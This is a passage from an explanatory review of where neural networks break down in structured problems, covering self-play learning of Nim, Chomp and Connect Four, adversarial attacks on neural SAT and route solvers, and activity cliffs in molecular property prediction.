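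Zhou and Riis tested the effect of wrong labels in supervised experiments, without any games. An LSTM had to judge whether the number of ones was odd or even in sparse to dense strings of 0, 1 and −1, the symbols they use to represent Nim boards. For each length from 20 to 100, they trained it with ten random seeds and counted a run as successful if accuracy passed 95% within 7.5 million training steps. Even with correct labels, more runs failed as the strings got longer. At length 100, the network could not learn parity when more than 5% of the labels were wrong.

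That threshold is surprisingly low, because reversing 5% of labels at random weakens the average correlation between the labels and any feature of the input by only 10%. The LSTM was probably already close to its limit at length 100. Self-play errors also depend on the players' weaknesses, so a threshold for random errors may not apply to them.

### Self-play with five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis published their main study in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026, four years after the first version. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on a board with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, then added a heap of 11 and later one of 13. The input had a 1 for each counter on the board, a 0 for each removed counter and a −1 between heaps. One LSTM layer with 128 units fed both the policy and value outputs.

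The value network's output counted as correct if it was positive for a won position and negative for a lost one. For comparison, the last column of the table comes from counting the positions with a nim-sum of zero.

| Heaps | Positions | Simulations per move | Value accuracy | Accuracy if the answer is always "won" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
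| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | near 50% | 93.6% |

A network that always answered "won" would have matched the five-heap result. For the larger boards, Zhou and Riis tested 10,000 randomly sampled positions. If they sampled uniformly, the networks for those boards did far worse than always answering "won" would have. This could be because about half of the training labels are "lost", even when most positions are won.

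The policy network was clearly better than random on five heaps, but barely so on seven.

From the five-heap starting position, the winning move is to take all nine counters from the last heap, and the policy network gave this move a probability of 97.9%. Removing two counters from the heap of seven changes the winning move to taking seven from the last heap, but the network's preference changed to taking eight, with a probability of 97.4%.

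Search did not correct this mistake. The value network correctly rated taking eight as a losing move, but the search almost never tried the winning move. That move's share of the simulations implies that the search tried it once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million. The search would have returned to the move if the first visit had produced a good estimate, so the value network presumably misjudged the position that follows the winning move.

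In a six-heap position with heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move is to take all ten counters from the last heap. The program estimated an 81% chance of winning after taking nine, but leaving one counter makes that a losing move. This time the policy network was less confident in its wrong choices, and the search found the winning move with 65,536 simulations, about 1,100 times as many as the program used per move in training.

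The seven-heap program had almost no preference between moves in the starting position, and it rated the resulting positions as about even. Three moves win: taking three from the heap of 9, seven from the heap of 11, or eleven from the heap of 13. After 4.2 million simulations, the last two had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, less than an equal share among the 49 legal moves. (The paper prints the first move as taking seven, so its figures for that move are unreliable.)

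### Winning from the start and playing well everywhere

Zhou and Riis call a program a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent. An *expert* chooses a best move in every position that can legally arise. A champion can choose wrong moves in many positions if it can keep the game from reaching them.

On the board with one heap of two counters and many single counters, a champion only needs to memorise the first move. An expert must take both counters from the larger heap if the number of single counters remaining is even, and one if it is odd. The player to move can win every such position, so the value network could evaluate them all correctly without computing parity, but the policy network must compute it to choose the right move.

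Zhou and Riis measured the champion's strength with Elo ratings calculated from games against earlier versions of the same program. The rating rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, it stalled after about 420 rounds of training. A higher rating shows that the program has improved on its predecessors, but not that it would win from the starting position against a perfect opponent. A match against a player who uses the nim-sum would test that directly.

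### Is parity the cause?

Zhou and Riis ran two further self-play experiments to find out whether parity or their training method caused the problem. In one, they replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position. On five heaps, the tables chose moves with about 80% accuracy, roughly twice that of the policy network. So self-play produced useful information about many positions, but the policy network failed to learn it. The tables' value accuracy is less informative because it is below the 90% that always giving the same answer would achieve.

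In the other experiment, one player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. The policy network learned the best strategy within ten rounds. But that strategy is just to take one counter from any of your own heaps, which requires almost no information about the board. The network's success shows that the program worked, but not that parity is what makes ordinary Nim hard. A better control would be a game where the best move depends on the whole board but not on parity.

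The small scale of the training is another weakness. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes the training as heavy, but the researchers ran their simulations on eight processors, and the seven-heap experiment took about 200 hours of computing. At 100 games a round and about 16 moves a game, 500 rounds would yield 800,000 positions, including many repeats. Storing the winner for each of the 645,120 seven-heap positions takes about 80 kilobytes, so a larger network with enough correct examples could memorise them.

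The experiments therefore show how one small system failed, but they do not establish seven heaps as a limit for neural networks. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they have not proved the task impossible. They suggest trying networks that ignore the order of the heaps, because their order does not matter in Nim.

As heaps are added, a network eventually cannot memorise every position. An eighth heap of 15 counters would multiply the number of positions by 16, and each further, larger heap would multiply it by more. A network that learns only from positions and results must then find something close to the rule, and making the network larger does not by itself produce a more informative gradient.

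Wrong labels can also harm much larger models. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested language models that are rewarded during training when their answer matches a known solution. When the data contained wrong solutions, five refinements of the usual training algorithm did no better than the basic version. On difficult competition mathematics, the accuracy of the model trained on noisy data began to collapse after 400 steps, while a model trained on clean data kept improving. This comparison used 50% noise, so it does not show that 5% would be as harmful to these models.

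Nim is easier for a system that can reason in words or write code, because it can state the nim-sum rule and calculate the answer step by step. The failure of an LSTM that sees only positions is therefore poor evidence of what such a system can do.

### Using the previous position

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) proposes showing the network the previous position as well as the current one. The best move in Nim depends only on the current position, but knowing the previous one can simplify the calculation.

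Suppose you have just left your opponent with a nim-sum of zero. If the opponent reduces a heap from a to b, the new nim-sum is a ⊕ b, whatever the other heaps contain. You need to make a move that changes the nim-sum by the same amount. For example:

1. You leave heaps of 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero.
2. Your opponent reduces the 5 to 4. Since 5 ⊕ 4 = 1, the nim-sum is now 1.
3. You reduce the 3 to 2. Since 3 ⊕ 2 = 1, the nim-sum is zero again.

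The network now has to respond to a change in one heap rather than calculate over the whole board. Riis also proves that a restricted class of networks, with a fixed number of layers and coarse weights, cannot choose winning moves on arbitrarily large boards from the current position alone, but can when also given the previous position. The theorem does not cover ordinary networks, so Riis tested them separately.

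The test used a million correctly labelled examples with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. In each example, a perfect player left a nim-sum of zero, a random move followed, and the network had to find a winning reply. A network that saw only the current position chose a winning move about 8% of the time. By a rough count, a random legal move would win about 7% of the time. Because neither wrong labels nor self-play can explain this failure, it is better evidence that the nim-sum itself is hard to learn.

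A network of almost the same design that also received the previous position as input was right 54% of the time after 23 passes through the training data, and eventually reached 99.998% accuracy. At 23 passes, it had learned every binary digit of the answer except the last, and all but two of its 46,206 errors left a heap exactly one counter away from the right size.

This was a single training run, and nobody has shown that a program can discover the method through self-play. The method works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of zero, so it doesn't help with the first move of a game or after the program has made a mistake.

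Riis describes another method that needs only the current position. If both players always take one counter, the game lasts as many moves as there are counters, so the first player wins exactly when the total is odd. This playout gives the last digit of the nim-sum, and similar simple policies give the others. A network trained to imitate four such policies correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as won or lost, compared with 76.8% for the one-counter policy alone. Two of the four policies produced the right result in only about 74% of positions, but their errors did not affect the final classification.

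### Chomp and Connect Four

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tested whether earlier positions also help in Chomp. The game starts with a rectangle of squares. On each turn, a player removes a square along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

Like Nim, Chomp is an *impartial game*, in which both players have the same moves available in any position. Sprague and Grundy proved in the 1930s that every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap. The heap's size is the smallest whole number, counting from zero, that is not assigned to any position reachable in one move. A position is lost for the player to move if its number is zero. Kong and colleagues used this result to calculate the true answers. They used an existing perfect solver for Connect Four, where players drop discs into columns and try to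 line up four.

They compared ordinary self-play with a version that gave the network the three most recent positions and another that added the solver's best moves to the training targets. For each version, they examined 60 full games and a smaller set of positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Best moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Best moves from random positions |
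|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Self-play | 60.9% | 0 | 17 of 34 |
| | With recent positions | 48.3% | 0 | 6 of 34 |
| | With solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Self-play | 47.4% | 0 | 14 of 35 |
| | With recent positions | 46.3% | 0 | 10 of 35 |
| | With solver's moves | 100% | 60 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Self-play | 78.5% | 0 | 33 of 56 |
| | With solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 | 43 of 56 |

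The recent positions did not help the program in Chomp, and it did worse with them on the smaller board. Kong and colleagues point out that a Chomp move can remove a large part of the board, so the change does not yield a simple calculation like a ⊕ b. The program also got the first move wrong in every game, so it did not start from the kind of position that Riis's method requires.

In the games that the researchers traced on square Chomp boards, ordinary self-play found a winning move whenever there was one. Those boards have a much simpler solution. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, equivalent to two equal heaps in Nim. The first player then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other arm.

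Training on the solver's moves helped most, but it requires a solver and did not always produce an expert. On the 10 × 11 board, the program played all 60 games from the start perfectly but chose a wrong move in 6 of the 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues describe the Chomp result as perfect play in a conference abstract, but the full paper limits that description to games from the start on this board.

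The study also measured how often the player to move won from a lost position, which gives that position a wrong label. With ordinary self-play on the 10 × 11 board, the rate was 4.3%, compared with 14.4% in Connect Four. But on the 9 × 10 board, the rate rose from 3.1% to 14.0% with the solver's help, although the program played much better. Wrong labels alone therefore cannot explain the differences in play.

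Self-play training can also leave a program playing imperfectly in games unlike Nim. Connect Four is not an impartial game, and its solution does not depend on a nim-sum, but the self-play program still made mistakes in every game, usually starting within the first few moves. Some of these "mistakes" may only have delayed a victory, because the solver's scores favour the fastest win.

### A chess position built like Nim

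Zhou and Riis also constructed a chess position that resembles Nim with heaps of 3 and 2. White has a king on g1 and pawns on a2, c3, f6 and h6. Black has a king on g8 and pawns on a5, c7, f3 and h3. It is White's turn.

The first player to move on the right-hand side loses. On the left, the opposing pawns on the c-file have three empty squares between them, and those on the a-file have two. These gaps act as the heaps, and each pawn move shortens one of them. The player who runs out of pawn moves on the left has to move on the right.

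White wins by advancing the pawn from c3 to c4. Both gaps are then two squares long, and White can copy each of Black's moves in the other gap. Moving the other pawn from a2 to a4 loses, because Black replies with c7 to c6 and makes the last pawn move on the left. (The resemblance to Nim is not exact, since a pawn can advance two squares only on its first move.)

Leela's policy network gave the losing move a2–a4 a probability of 50.4% and the winning move c3–c4 20.7%. But its value network gave White a 90.3% chance of winning after c3–c4 and 18.4% after a2–a4, and the search switched to the winning move after examining three positions.

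## Satisfiability and route planning: changes with a provable answer

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether a logical formula can be made true. Researchers usually write the formula as a list of *clauses*, all of which must be true. Each clause is a list of *literals*, which are variables or their negations, and at least one literal in each clause must be true. For example, this formula has two clauses:

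(a or b or not c) and (a or c)

Setting a and c to true and b to false satisfies the formula. Adding the clause (not a) leaves only one solution, in which a is false and b and c are true. Adding (not b) as well leaves no solution, so that one short clause changes the correct answer from "satisfiable" to "unsatisfiable".

The travelling salesperson problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a map once. In the yes-or-no version, the task is to decide whether such a trip exists within a given length. Lowering that limit from just above the shortest length to just below it changes the answer from yes to no.

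A short rule determines which player can win from any Nim position. No known method quickly finds the answer for every formula or every map, although conventional solvers handle many practical formulas with millions of variables.

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained a network called NeuroSAT on pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one not. They added random clauses until a formula became unsatisfiable, then negated one literal in the last clause. This makes the formula satisfiable again, because any solution to the earlier clauses makes every literal in the original last clause false. With 40 variables, the two formulas differ in one literal out of about a thousand.

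NeuroSAT represents each literal and clause as a node in a graph and connects each clause to the literals in it. Connected nodes exchange messages for 26 rounds, and the network then combines a score from each literal to predict whether the formula is satisfiable. It correctly classified 96% of unsatisfiable formulas and 73% of satisfiable ones. An LSTM trained on the same task did no better than chance, even on its training data.

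### Changes that keep the answer known

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, call a set of perturbations *sound* if the true answer to every perturbed problem is provably known. They use three rules for formulas:

- In a satisfiable formula with a known solution, literals may be added or removed as long as every clause keeps one literal that the solution makes true.
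- In an unsatisfiable formula, literals may be removed as long as no clause becomes empty. Each removal takes away one way of making a clause true, so it cannot create a solution.
- In an unsatisfiable formula, clauses may be added, removed or changed as long as some contradictory set of clauses, called an unsatisfiable core, stays intact.

The two-clause formula has a solution in which a and c are true and b is false. In the first clause, only the literal a is true, so we can remove b and "not c" but must keep a. In the second, both literals are true, so we can remove either one. The same solution still satisfies the shortened formula (a) and (c).

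The rules forbid some changes that would keep the formula satisfiable. For example, removing a from the first clause leaves (b or not c) and (a or c), which is satisfied when a is true and c is false. The first rule forbids this change because the known solution does not satisfy the new formula.

For routes, the perturbation adds a city Z. Placing it between cities A and B lengthens a route by

detour(A, B) = distance(A, Z) + distance(Z, B) − distance(A, B)

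Suppose P and Q are neighbours on the shortest route, and the detour between them is smaller than the detour between any other two cities. Then the new shortest route is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q. To see why, let R and S be the neighbours of Z on the new shortest route:

1. Removing Z from the new route gives a route through the old cities, which can't be shorter than the old optimum. So new length − detour(R, S) ≥ old length.
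2. Inserting Z between P and Q in the old route gives a valid new route. So old length + detour(P, Q) ≥ new length.
3. Together, these give detour(P, Q) ≥ detour(R, S). Since P and Q have the smallest detour, R and S must be P and Q.

The shortest route through four cities at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 has length 4. If a new city lies inside the square, 0.1 above the midpoint of the bottom side, visiting it between the two bottom corners adds about 0.02 to the route. Visiting it between any other pair of corners adds about 0.13 or more, so the new shortest route is about 4.02 long. A city in the exact centre fails the test because it adds the same length on all four sides.

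Once someone has solved the original problem, the answer to the perturbed one follows without a solver, human judges, or a stronger program like the examiner used in Go. A sound perturbation of any size has a known answer, unlike a large change to a photograph, so the size limit only controls how far the test moves from the original problems.

### Attacks on NeuroSAT

Geisler and colleagues trained their own copy of NeuroSAT and attacked it with projected gradient descent. A literal is either in a clause or not, but the attack temporarily allows membership values between 0 and 1. After 500 steps, it converts these values into 20 ordinary formulas and keeps the one that harms the prediction most. The attack could change up to 5% of the literals, or add 25% more clauses to an unsatisfiable formula.

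The table shows accuracy on unchanged formulas, randomly changed formulas, and formulas changed by the attack. It also includes a network trained on 10% more data and one trained for ten extra rounds that included perturbed formulas.

| Variables | Training | Unchanged | Random changes | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 | Standard | 89.1% | 86.4% | 50.0% |
| | More data | 89.1% | 86.3% | 49.6% |
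| | Adversarial | 89.6% | 87.3% | 54.0% |
| 50–100 | Standard | 81.1% | 78.6% | 39.4% |
| | More data | 81.2% | 79.0% | 37.9% |
| | Adversarial | 82.7% | 80.8% | 44.4% |

Satisfiable formulas were much easier to attack than unsatisfiable ones. A single gradient step cut accuracy on them from 79% to 26%, while a random change within the same limit cut it only to 74%. Changing just 0.2% of the literals brought accuracy below 50%. For unsatisfiable formulas, removing literals led to a wrong prediction in about 30% of cases.

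The imbalance probably comes from how NeuroSAT works. Selsam and colleagues found that it predicts "unsatisfiable" with low confidence until it finds a solution, and that they could read a solution from its internal activity for 70% of satisfiable formulas. An attack on a satisfiable formula therefore only has to stop the network from finding a solution. Removing literals can help by eliminating other solutions while preserving the known one.

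Geisler and colleagues timed two conventional solvers on 100 formulas to check whether the attack just makes formulas harder. On attacked satisfiable formulas, one solver took about 40% longer and the other about the same time as before. On unsatisfiable formulas with literals removed, both were more than five times faster. Since NeuroSAT still got some of these easier formulas wrong, much of the difficulty must be specific to the network.

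Geisler and colleagues suspect that NeuroSAT relies on superficial clues in its training data, though they also consider that the network may be too limited. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025), however, reports that similar networks generalised beyond their training data when given more computation, which suggests that they learned more than superficial patterns. NeuroSAT can also solve larger formulas than it saw in training if it runs for more rounds. These findings are compatible with the attacks if the network has learned a real search procedure that small, well-chosen changes can disrupt.

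Adversarial training also helped a little with other data. Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 67.0% on formulas with 100–300 variables, and from 86.0% to 86.9% on UNI3SAT, an external collection. It fell from 66.1% to 63.7% on SATLIB, another collection, but results there varied by about three points between training runs. When altering satisfiable training formulas, the researchers had to limit changes to 1% of the literals, because larger changes made the network worse.

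### Attacks on route solvers

Geisler and colleagues also added up to five cities to route problems. One network had to decide whether a route within a given length existed. The limit was 2% above or below the length of the shortest possible route. When a route within the limit existed, adding cities usually fooled the network.

A second network, ConvTSP, predicts the route itself. On problems with 20 cities, adding five cities made its routes more than 2% longer than the optimum on average. That is almost as bad as a simple hand-written rule, whose routes are on average 2.3% longer than the optimum on ordinary problems.

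*A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces a way to test solvers when the optimum is unknown. The test makes only changes that cannot worsen the optimum, such as halving the distance between two cities. If the solver then returns a longer route than before, the gap between its route and the shortest one has grown by at least the increase in length. Like the consistency checks in chess, this proves that the solver made an error but doesn't provide the right answer.

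Their attack needs only the solver's outputs, so it also works on conventional programs. On problems with 100 cities where distances depend on the direction of travel, it lengthened routes by 2.0% for MatNet, a neural solver, by 0.6% for LKH3, a leading conventional solver, and by 5.0% for a simple rule that always visits the nearest remaining city. In a task of choosing sets that cover as much as possible, the conventional solver CBC lost 30% of its score under a half-second time limit. Conventional solvers can therefore also be sensitive to harmless changes, although LKH3 was clearly more robust than MatNet.

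### Why accuracy and robustness need not conflict

Robust image classifiers usually lose some accuracy on unchanged images. Geisler and colleagues argue that nothing forces this trade-off when every perturbed problem has an exact answer. Write y(x) for the true answer to problem x, and G(x) for its perturbation set, including x itself:

ordinary error = the average over x of [f(x) ≠ y(x)]

robust error = the average over x of max over x′ in G(x) of [f(x′) ≠ y(x′)]

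The formula for images compared every prediction with the original label y, while this one compares each prediction with the true answer to the perturbed problem. A perfect solver is right about every x′, so its ordinary and robust errors are both zero. Because G(x) includes x, the ordinary error can never exceed the robust error. So if a perfect solver is among the available models, any model that minimises the robust error also has zero ordinary error.

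A perfect solver exists, since a program can try every combination of values. But that takes far too long for large formulas, and the argument doesn't show whether training would find a practical solver. It also doesn't apply if every available model makes some errors, in which case the model with the lowest ordinary error may not have the lowest robust error.

The condition that the model be expressive enough is a demanding one. Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, describe formulas that standard graph networks cannot tell apart, whatever their weights. One formula requires

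a = c, a ≠ b and b ≠ c

The constraints a ≠ b, b ≠ c and a = c are satisfiable together, for example with a and c true and b false. Replacing b ≠ c with b = c makes them unsatisfiable. Each version can be written as six two-literal clauses, with each literal appearing in exactly two of them. All literal nodes therefore receive the same messages in every round, and the network gives both formulas the same output. Training cannot remove this excessive invariance. The example is also a parity problem, because three such constraints in a ring are satisfiable only if the number of ≠ signs is even.

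Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that even much more powerful graph networks cannot tell some larger pairs of formulas apart. They also tested 448 satisfiable formulas from solver competitions and found that a standard network could distinguish the literals well enough to represent a solution for only 234 of them. Nearly all random formulas passed this test, so an inability to distinguish literals probably doesn't explain NeuroSAT's errors on them. But passing the test doesn't show that a network can find a solution, which is much harder than representing one.

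Adding random numbers to the nodes removes the symmetry. *MILP-SAT-GNN* (2025) proves that networks with these random numbers can approximate satisfiability to any desired error rate, but this again shows only that suitable weights exist.

In *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024) found a trade-off in practice. They attacked POMO, a neural route solver, by moving the cities in 100-city problems, and used a conventional solver to find the true optimum. The table shows how much longer the networks' routes were than the optimum.

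| Training | Unchanged problems | Attacked problems |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one network | 0.144% | 35.8% |
| Adversarial, one network | 0.365% | 0.330% |
| Adversarial, three networks | 0.255% | 0.243% |
| Adversarial, three networks trained together | 0.118% | 0.217% |

Adversarial training of a single network removed nearly all the damage from the attack but more than doubled the excess route length on unchanged problems. Three networks trained together, with a fourth learning which problems each should train on, did better than the original network on both attacked and unchanged problems. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a single network lacked the capacity to do well on both, which fits the theory. However, the three-network results count the best of three routes for each problem, which gives them an advantage over a single network. The attack was also not limited to small changes,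 so 35.8% does not measure sensitivity to slight movements of the cities.

### Why test scores can be too optimistic

Training a network requires many solved problems, and solving them exactly can be slow. A common shortcut is to generate problems with known answers, for example by choosing a solution first and building a formula around it. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, prove that any fast generator of this kind misses some possible problems.

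Suppose a fast program generates random formulas and correctly labels each one satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The random choices behind each formula are then a short proof of its label, since anyone can rerun the program with the same choices and get the same result. Every satisfiable formula has a short proof, namely a solution, but computer scientists generally believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have none (this assumption is written NP ≠ coNP). If they are right, the program can never produce those formulas, and the ones it does produce form an easier problem. A test set from the same program will not reveal the difference, because it lacks the same formulas.

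Yehuda and colleagues demonstrated this with the database problem of deciding whether one query's results always include another's. They solved a small set of examples exactly, then made 99 variants of each with random rewrites that preserve the answer. An LSTM reached 94.2% accuracy on new examples made the same way. It did worse on the complete set of 537 million small query pairs, where always answering "no" would be right more than 90% of the time. Its accuracy was lower still on a balanced set of larger queries.

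Those rewrites closely resemble the sound perturbations of Geisler and colleagues. When the rewrites were chosen at random, the test was too easy. NeuroSAT also coped well with random changes, losing less than three percentage points, but it lost about 40 when the attack chose them. A fast generator can therefore still provide a demanding test if a search picks the examples, although it can't produce the formulas that the theorem rules out.

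The theorem does not strictly apply to NeuroSAT, because an exact solver labelled its training formulas. Geisler and colleagues argue that the same problems can arise anyway, since any training set covers only a tiny part of the possible formulas.

In *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) argue that a solver should mainly fit the kind of problem it will face, and that a network of fixed size has to give something up to cover more kinds. They note that a delivery company often serves the same customers in different combinations. When they drew problems from a fixed pool of locations, neural solvers came closer to the performance of conventional ones and sometimes beat them. Failures on unfamiliar maps may matter little to such a company, but the solver's test scores are then correspondingly weak evidence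 of how well it plans routes in general.

In *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied neural solvers for route problems with two or three competing goals. Networks trained on evenly scattered cities fell further behind a conventional solver as the test maps became more varied. Adding adversarial problems to the training data improved results on both hard and unfamiliar maps.

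For satisfiability, *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) reports good results for graph networks on formulas with three literals per clause and 256 variables, the largest size used in training. Results were worse with 1,024 variables or four literals per clause, and a conventional algorithm did best overall.

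## Drug molecules and weather: models that react too little

A small change to a drug molecule or to the weather can have a large effect, and neural networks tend to respond too weakly, much as some image classifiers do when an edit changes the object in a picture. Researchers can prove the true answer for formulas and routes, but chemists have to measure it for drug molecules in a laboratory, with some error. Nobody can rerun the atmosphere with a slightly different wind, so meteorologists compare AI forecasts with physics-based simulations.

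### Similar molecules with different potency

Chemists usually expect molecules with similar structures to have similar effects. An *activity cliff* is an exception: two molecules with very similar structures, one of which acts much more strongly on the same protein. A common measure of this strength, or potency, is the inhibition constant Ki, which is lower for molecules that bind more tightly. Researchers usually put it on a logarithmic scale:

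pKi = −log₁₀(Ki in moles per litre)

A Ki of 10 nanomoles per litre gives a pKi of 8, and 1,000 nanomoles gives 6. Each unit is a tenfold difference.

A program can compare the structures of molecules using their *fingerprints*, which list the small groups of atoms each molecule contains. The *Tanimoto similarity* of two molecules is the number of groups they share divided by the number found in at least one of them.

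Suppose two molecules have 60 groups of atoms each and differ in one atom in the middle of a chain. If the fingerprint covers groups that reach up to two bonds from each atom, the changed atom belongs to nine of them: one that is just the atom, three that reach one bond, and five that reach two. The molecules share the other 51, so their similarity is 51 / (51 + 9 + 9), or 0.74.

The structure–activity landscape index, or SALI, of Guha and Van Drie divides the potency difference by the structural distance:

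SALI = |difference in pKi| / (1 − similarity)

If the two molecules have pKi values of 8 and 6, the index is 2 / 0.26, or about 7.7. A pair with the same potency difference but a similarity of 0.2 scores 2.5. The index becomes infinite when two different molecules have identical fingerprints, so it depends heavily on how the program calculates similarity.

*Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* (van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni, 2022) instead uses fixed thresholds. A pair of molecules counts as a cliff if their potencies differ at least tenfold and their similarity exceeds 90% on at least one of three measures. The first is Tanimoto similarity, the second is Tanimoto similarity between the molecules' cores only, and the third is based on how many edits turn one molecule's SMILES, a text code for molecules, into the other's. The example above falls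 short of 90% on the first measure but could exceed it on the third, because changing one character in a 40-character code leaves it 97.5% the same.

### Fingerprints and deep networks

Van Tilborg and colleagues tested 24 methods on 30 datasets, each containing the measured potencies of molecules on one protein. The datasets contained 35,632 different molecules in total. In each dataset, between 7% and 52% of the molecules belonged to at least one cliff. The methods learned from 80% of the molecules and predicted the potency of the rest.

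All the methods performed poorly on activity cliffs, and the deep networks generally did worse than simpler methods that used fingerprints or other hand-designed descriptions. How the molecules were described mattered more than which learning algorithm was used. *Correction to “Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs”* (2023) reports that a software bug had mislabelled some cliff pairs, but that retraining the models on corrected data led to the same conclusions.

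In *GraphCliff*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer networks. The table gives some of their root-mean-square errors, in logarithmic units and averaged over the 30 datasets. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Method | Input | Error on cliff molecules | Error on other molecules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Fingerprint | 0.751 | 0.629 | 0.122 |
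| GraphCliff | Graph | 0.757 | 0.619 | 0.138 |
| Chemprop | Graph | 0.816 | 0.694 | 0.122 |
| LSTM | SMILES text | 0.871 | 0.678 | 0.193 |
| Graph convolutional network | Graph | 0.974 | 0.892 | 0.082 |
| Message-passing network | Graph | 1.120 | 1.087 | 0.033 |

The support vector machine, a method from the 1990s, still has the lowest average error on cliffs. GraphCliff's error is very close on cliffs and slightly lower on other molecules. An error of 0.75 means a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of five to six.

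The standard graph networks have the smallest differences in error between cliff molecules and other molecules because they do badly on both. The graph convolutional network's error is 0.22 higher than the support vector machine's on cliffs and 0.26 higher on other molecules, so its high cliff error is poor evidence of a special weakness with cliffs. There is better evidence of such a weakness in the LSTM, which is nearly as accurate as the support vector machine on other molecules but clearly worse on cliffs.

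Much of the supposed gap between graph networks and fingerprints could come from how well researchers tuned the networks. Kim and colleagues report an overall error of 0.914 for their graph convolutional network and 0.671 for the support vector machine. On the same 30 datasets, Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026), in *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, report 0.674 for a graph convolutional network, though the two studies may have divided the data differently.

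### Why graph networks make similar molecules look alike

A graph network for molecules passes messages much as NeuroSAT does, with atoms as nodes and bonds as connections. After several rounds, the numbers describing different atoms can become nearly the same, a problem known as over-smoothing. The network then combines these numbers into a single list, its *representation* of the molecule, and uses it to predict the potency.

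Combining the atoms' numbers shrinks small changes further. If the network averages over 30 atoms, changing one atom's numbers shifts the average by a thirtieth as much. In the fingerprint example, changing one atom altered 18 of the 69 entries.

Kim and colleagues checked this on one protein with many cliffs. They measured the distance between the two molecules in each cliff pair in different representations and compared those distances with the potency differences. In two standard graph networks, the distances were small and fell within a narrow range. The rank correlation between distance and potency difference was 0.04 for the graph convolutional network and 0.10 for the message-passing network. It was 0.21 for GraphCliff, which adjusts how much information each atom receives from distant parts of the molecule.

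However, fingerprints reached only 0.11, about the same as the message-passing network, even though they predicted potency far better. The distance between representations therefore doesn't determine prediction accuracy. A later step in the network can still amplify a small difference if the training data show that it matters.

Surendran and Miranda-Quintana tested a direct remedy by adding a *contrastive loss* to the training objective. This loss penalises the network when molecules with very different potencies have similar representations. On the dataset they examined, ordinary training left the distances between representations unrelated to potency, while several contrastive losses separated the molecules much better. But the new losses did not clearly improve potency predictions. Two of them reduced the cliff error slightly, to 0.762 and 0.766, still above the support vector machine's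 0.751.

Near-identical representations are therefore at most part of the problem. The network may learn to separate the cliffs in its training data without learning which changes will cause a cliff in a new molecule. The datasets are also small, with about 600 to 3,700 molecules each.

### Tests that focus on cliffs

If few molecules are on cliffs, an average over all molecules hides the errors on those few, so Van Tilborg and colleagues recommend reporting the cliff error separately. *Multi-channel learning for integrating structural hierarchies into context-dependent molecular representation* (2025) compares 13 methods on their datasets using R-squared rather than error, on the grounds that ranking molecules correctly matters more in practice than the exact error.

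Neither measure shows whether a model reacted too little. Suppose the true pKi values of a pair are 8 and 6, a difference of 2. Predictions of 7.1 and 6.9 are each off by 0.9 and differ by only 0.2. Predictions of 8.9 and 5.1 are also each off by 0.9, but they differ by 3.8. A direct test of excessive invariance would compare the predicted difference for each pair with the measured one.

In *When Molecular Similarity Works*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a method called CliffSplit to change how the data are divided. It looks for pairs of very similar molecules that differ greatly in some property, then puts one molecule from as many pairs as possible in the test set and the other in the training set. A random division often puts both in the training set, where the model can memorise them.

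For three properties in QM9, a collection of small molecules, errors were at least 15% higher in the regions with the most severe cliffs than in smooth regions. Giving molecules near cliffs more weight in training narrowed the gap by up to 30% on a different task, predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat.

The QM9 pairs only loosely resemble activity cliffs, though. Even in the most severe group, their average Tanimoto similarity was only about 0.11. Many of these pairs share little structure, so their different properties are less surprising.

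### Where to change a molecule and what to change

Cuccarese (2026), in *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry*, asks a more practical question. A chemist has a molecule but no potency data for related ones, and wants to know which position to modify first. The study used 25 million pairs of molecules that differ at a single position, covering 50 proteins. For each position, it calculated the average of

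|difference in potency| / (number of atoms in the larger swapped group + 1)

where the count leaves out hydrogen. Replacing a fluorine atom with a methyl group, each of which counts as one atom, gives 2/2 = 1 if the potency changes a hundredfold. The same potency change from attaching a six-atom ring gives only 2/7, or about 0.29.

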